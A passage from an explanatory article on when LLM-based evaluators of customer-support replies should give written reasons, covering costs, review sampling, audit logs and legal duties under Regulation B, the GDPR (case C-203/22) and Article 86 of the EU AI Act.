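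PromptQL also suggests tracking how often reviewers overturn the model. A low rate may mean that the model is right or that the reviewers have stopped reading. The manager can tell these apart by adding a few replies known to be bad, each with a confident "yes", and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### When the numbers are enough

A model that gives no reasons is well suited to sorting incoming messages by department. The desk gets 10,000 messages a day, the list of departments is fixed, and a colleague can correct a wrong choice in a minute by forwarding the message. Each forwarded message also supplies a label, so the manager can measure the error rate and adjust the cut-off.

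When 10,000 messages a day are sorted into categories such as billing, nobody would read an explanation for each one. At Jev's price, sorting them would cost 21 cents a day if each message had 500 tokens. Langfuse puts a typical assessment by an LLM judge at 1 to 10 cents, or 100 to 1,000 dollars a day for the same messages, and Arize says explanations roughly double the cost of an LLM judge.

All of these conditions matter. At 20 messages a day, the saving is too small to justify giving up the reasons. If the question is open, such as what is wrong with a reply, no list of options will cover the answers. Without labels, the manager can't tell whether a confidence of 0.9 means an error rate of 2% or 20%. And if a single error can be serious, good average accuracy does little to help the person that error affects.

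Some checks need neither a number nor a reason from a model. Pydantic, which makes developer tools, recommends ordinary code for checking required fields, forbidden strings and numeric ranges, because such checks cost nothing and give the same result every time. For example, a program can search a reply for the order number and correctly report that it is missing.

### When to ask for a written reason

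Arize describes a common compromise for busy applications, which is to turn explanations on while developing an evaluator and off once it is stable. This saves money, but new kinds of failure appear mostly after release, when the explanations are gone. Turning explanations off can also change the verdicts if the judge writes its explanation before its label. Datadog's *What Is LLM-as-a-Judge?* notes that reasoning first tends to improve agreement with human labels on judgements that take several steps, so accuracy figures measured with explanations on may not apply once they are off.

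A better compromise is to ask for reasons only where somebody will read them. The manager can have a decision model screen every reply and an LLM judge assess the failures and a random sample of the passes. With 2,000 failures and 200 sampled passes a day, the LLM assessments cost 22 dollars a day at 1 cent each. The LLM should judge each reply afresh, without seeing the first verdict, because any explanation it gave for Jev's "no" would be a guess.

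Disputes call for a different kind of reason. PromptQL recommends logging the input, the wording of the question, the probabilities, the model version, the cut-off and any human action, and argues that for Jev "this record is the explanation". With this log, the manager can rerun the decision and prove that the program applied the usual cut-off, but can't explain the 0.69. If an employee objects that the reply was fine, someone needs to read it, compare it with the desk's rules and write down the reasons for a new decision, though these won't explain the original one.

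An author who has to improve a text needs to know every fault that matters. For faults that the manager expects, a prewritten comment for each narrow question may be enough. Such comments are cheap, contain nothing invented, and are wrong only when the narrow verdict is wrong. For a long essay or a complicated complaint, no set of prewritten comments will cover what a good reader would notice, so a person or an LLM has to write the feedback.

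### Legal duties to give reasons

When a verdict decides whether a person gets a loan or a job, the law may require reasons whether or not the company finds them useful. Under Regulation B in the United States, a lender can't give a failing score as its reason for denying credit, even if its model returns only a number.

The official interpretation of Regulation B describes ways to derive the reasons for a rejection from a scoring system. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, and to name the factors with the largest shortfalls. If those applicants averaged 25 points for credit history and 22 for income, and the rejected applicant got 10 and 20, credit history is the main reason. A decision model doesn't assign points to each factor, so its user would have to ask it about each factor separately, or estimate each factor's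 effect by editing applications and show that the estimates are accurate.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth about 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this requirement, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough.

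The court also suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. This suits decision models surprisingly well, because a company can change one fact in the application, run the model again and report whether the verdict changed, all without a model that writes text. The company still has to choose which facts to change, and an honest report would include combinations of changes where no single change is enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must submit the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's.

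Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people the right to ask an organisation that uses an AI system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of most systems on the Act's high-risk list, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. A log entry that a program rejected a candidate because 0.42 is below 0.50 describes the system's role, but it would hardly count as an explanation of the decision's main elements.

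Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the main duties for systems on the high-risk list to 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on that list, so it is uncertain how far anyone can rely on the article before then.

The high-risk list includes systems that select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or evaluate employees' performance. Checking whether a reply resolves a request does not by itself put a model on the list. But suppose the manager at an EU company calculates a pass rate for each employee who still writes replies, and pays a bonus only above 80%. The manager is now using the same verdicts to evaluate employees. An employee at 78% could point out that the judge fails 5% of good replies, which lowers the pass rate even of someone whose replies are nearly all acceptable, and could ask which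 replies failed and what was wrong with them.
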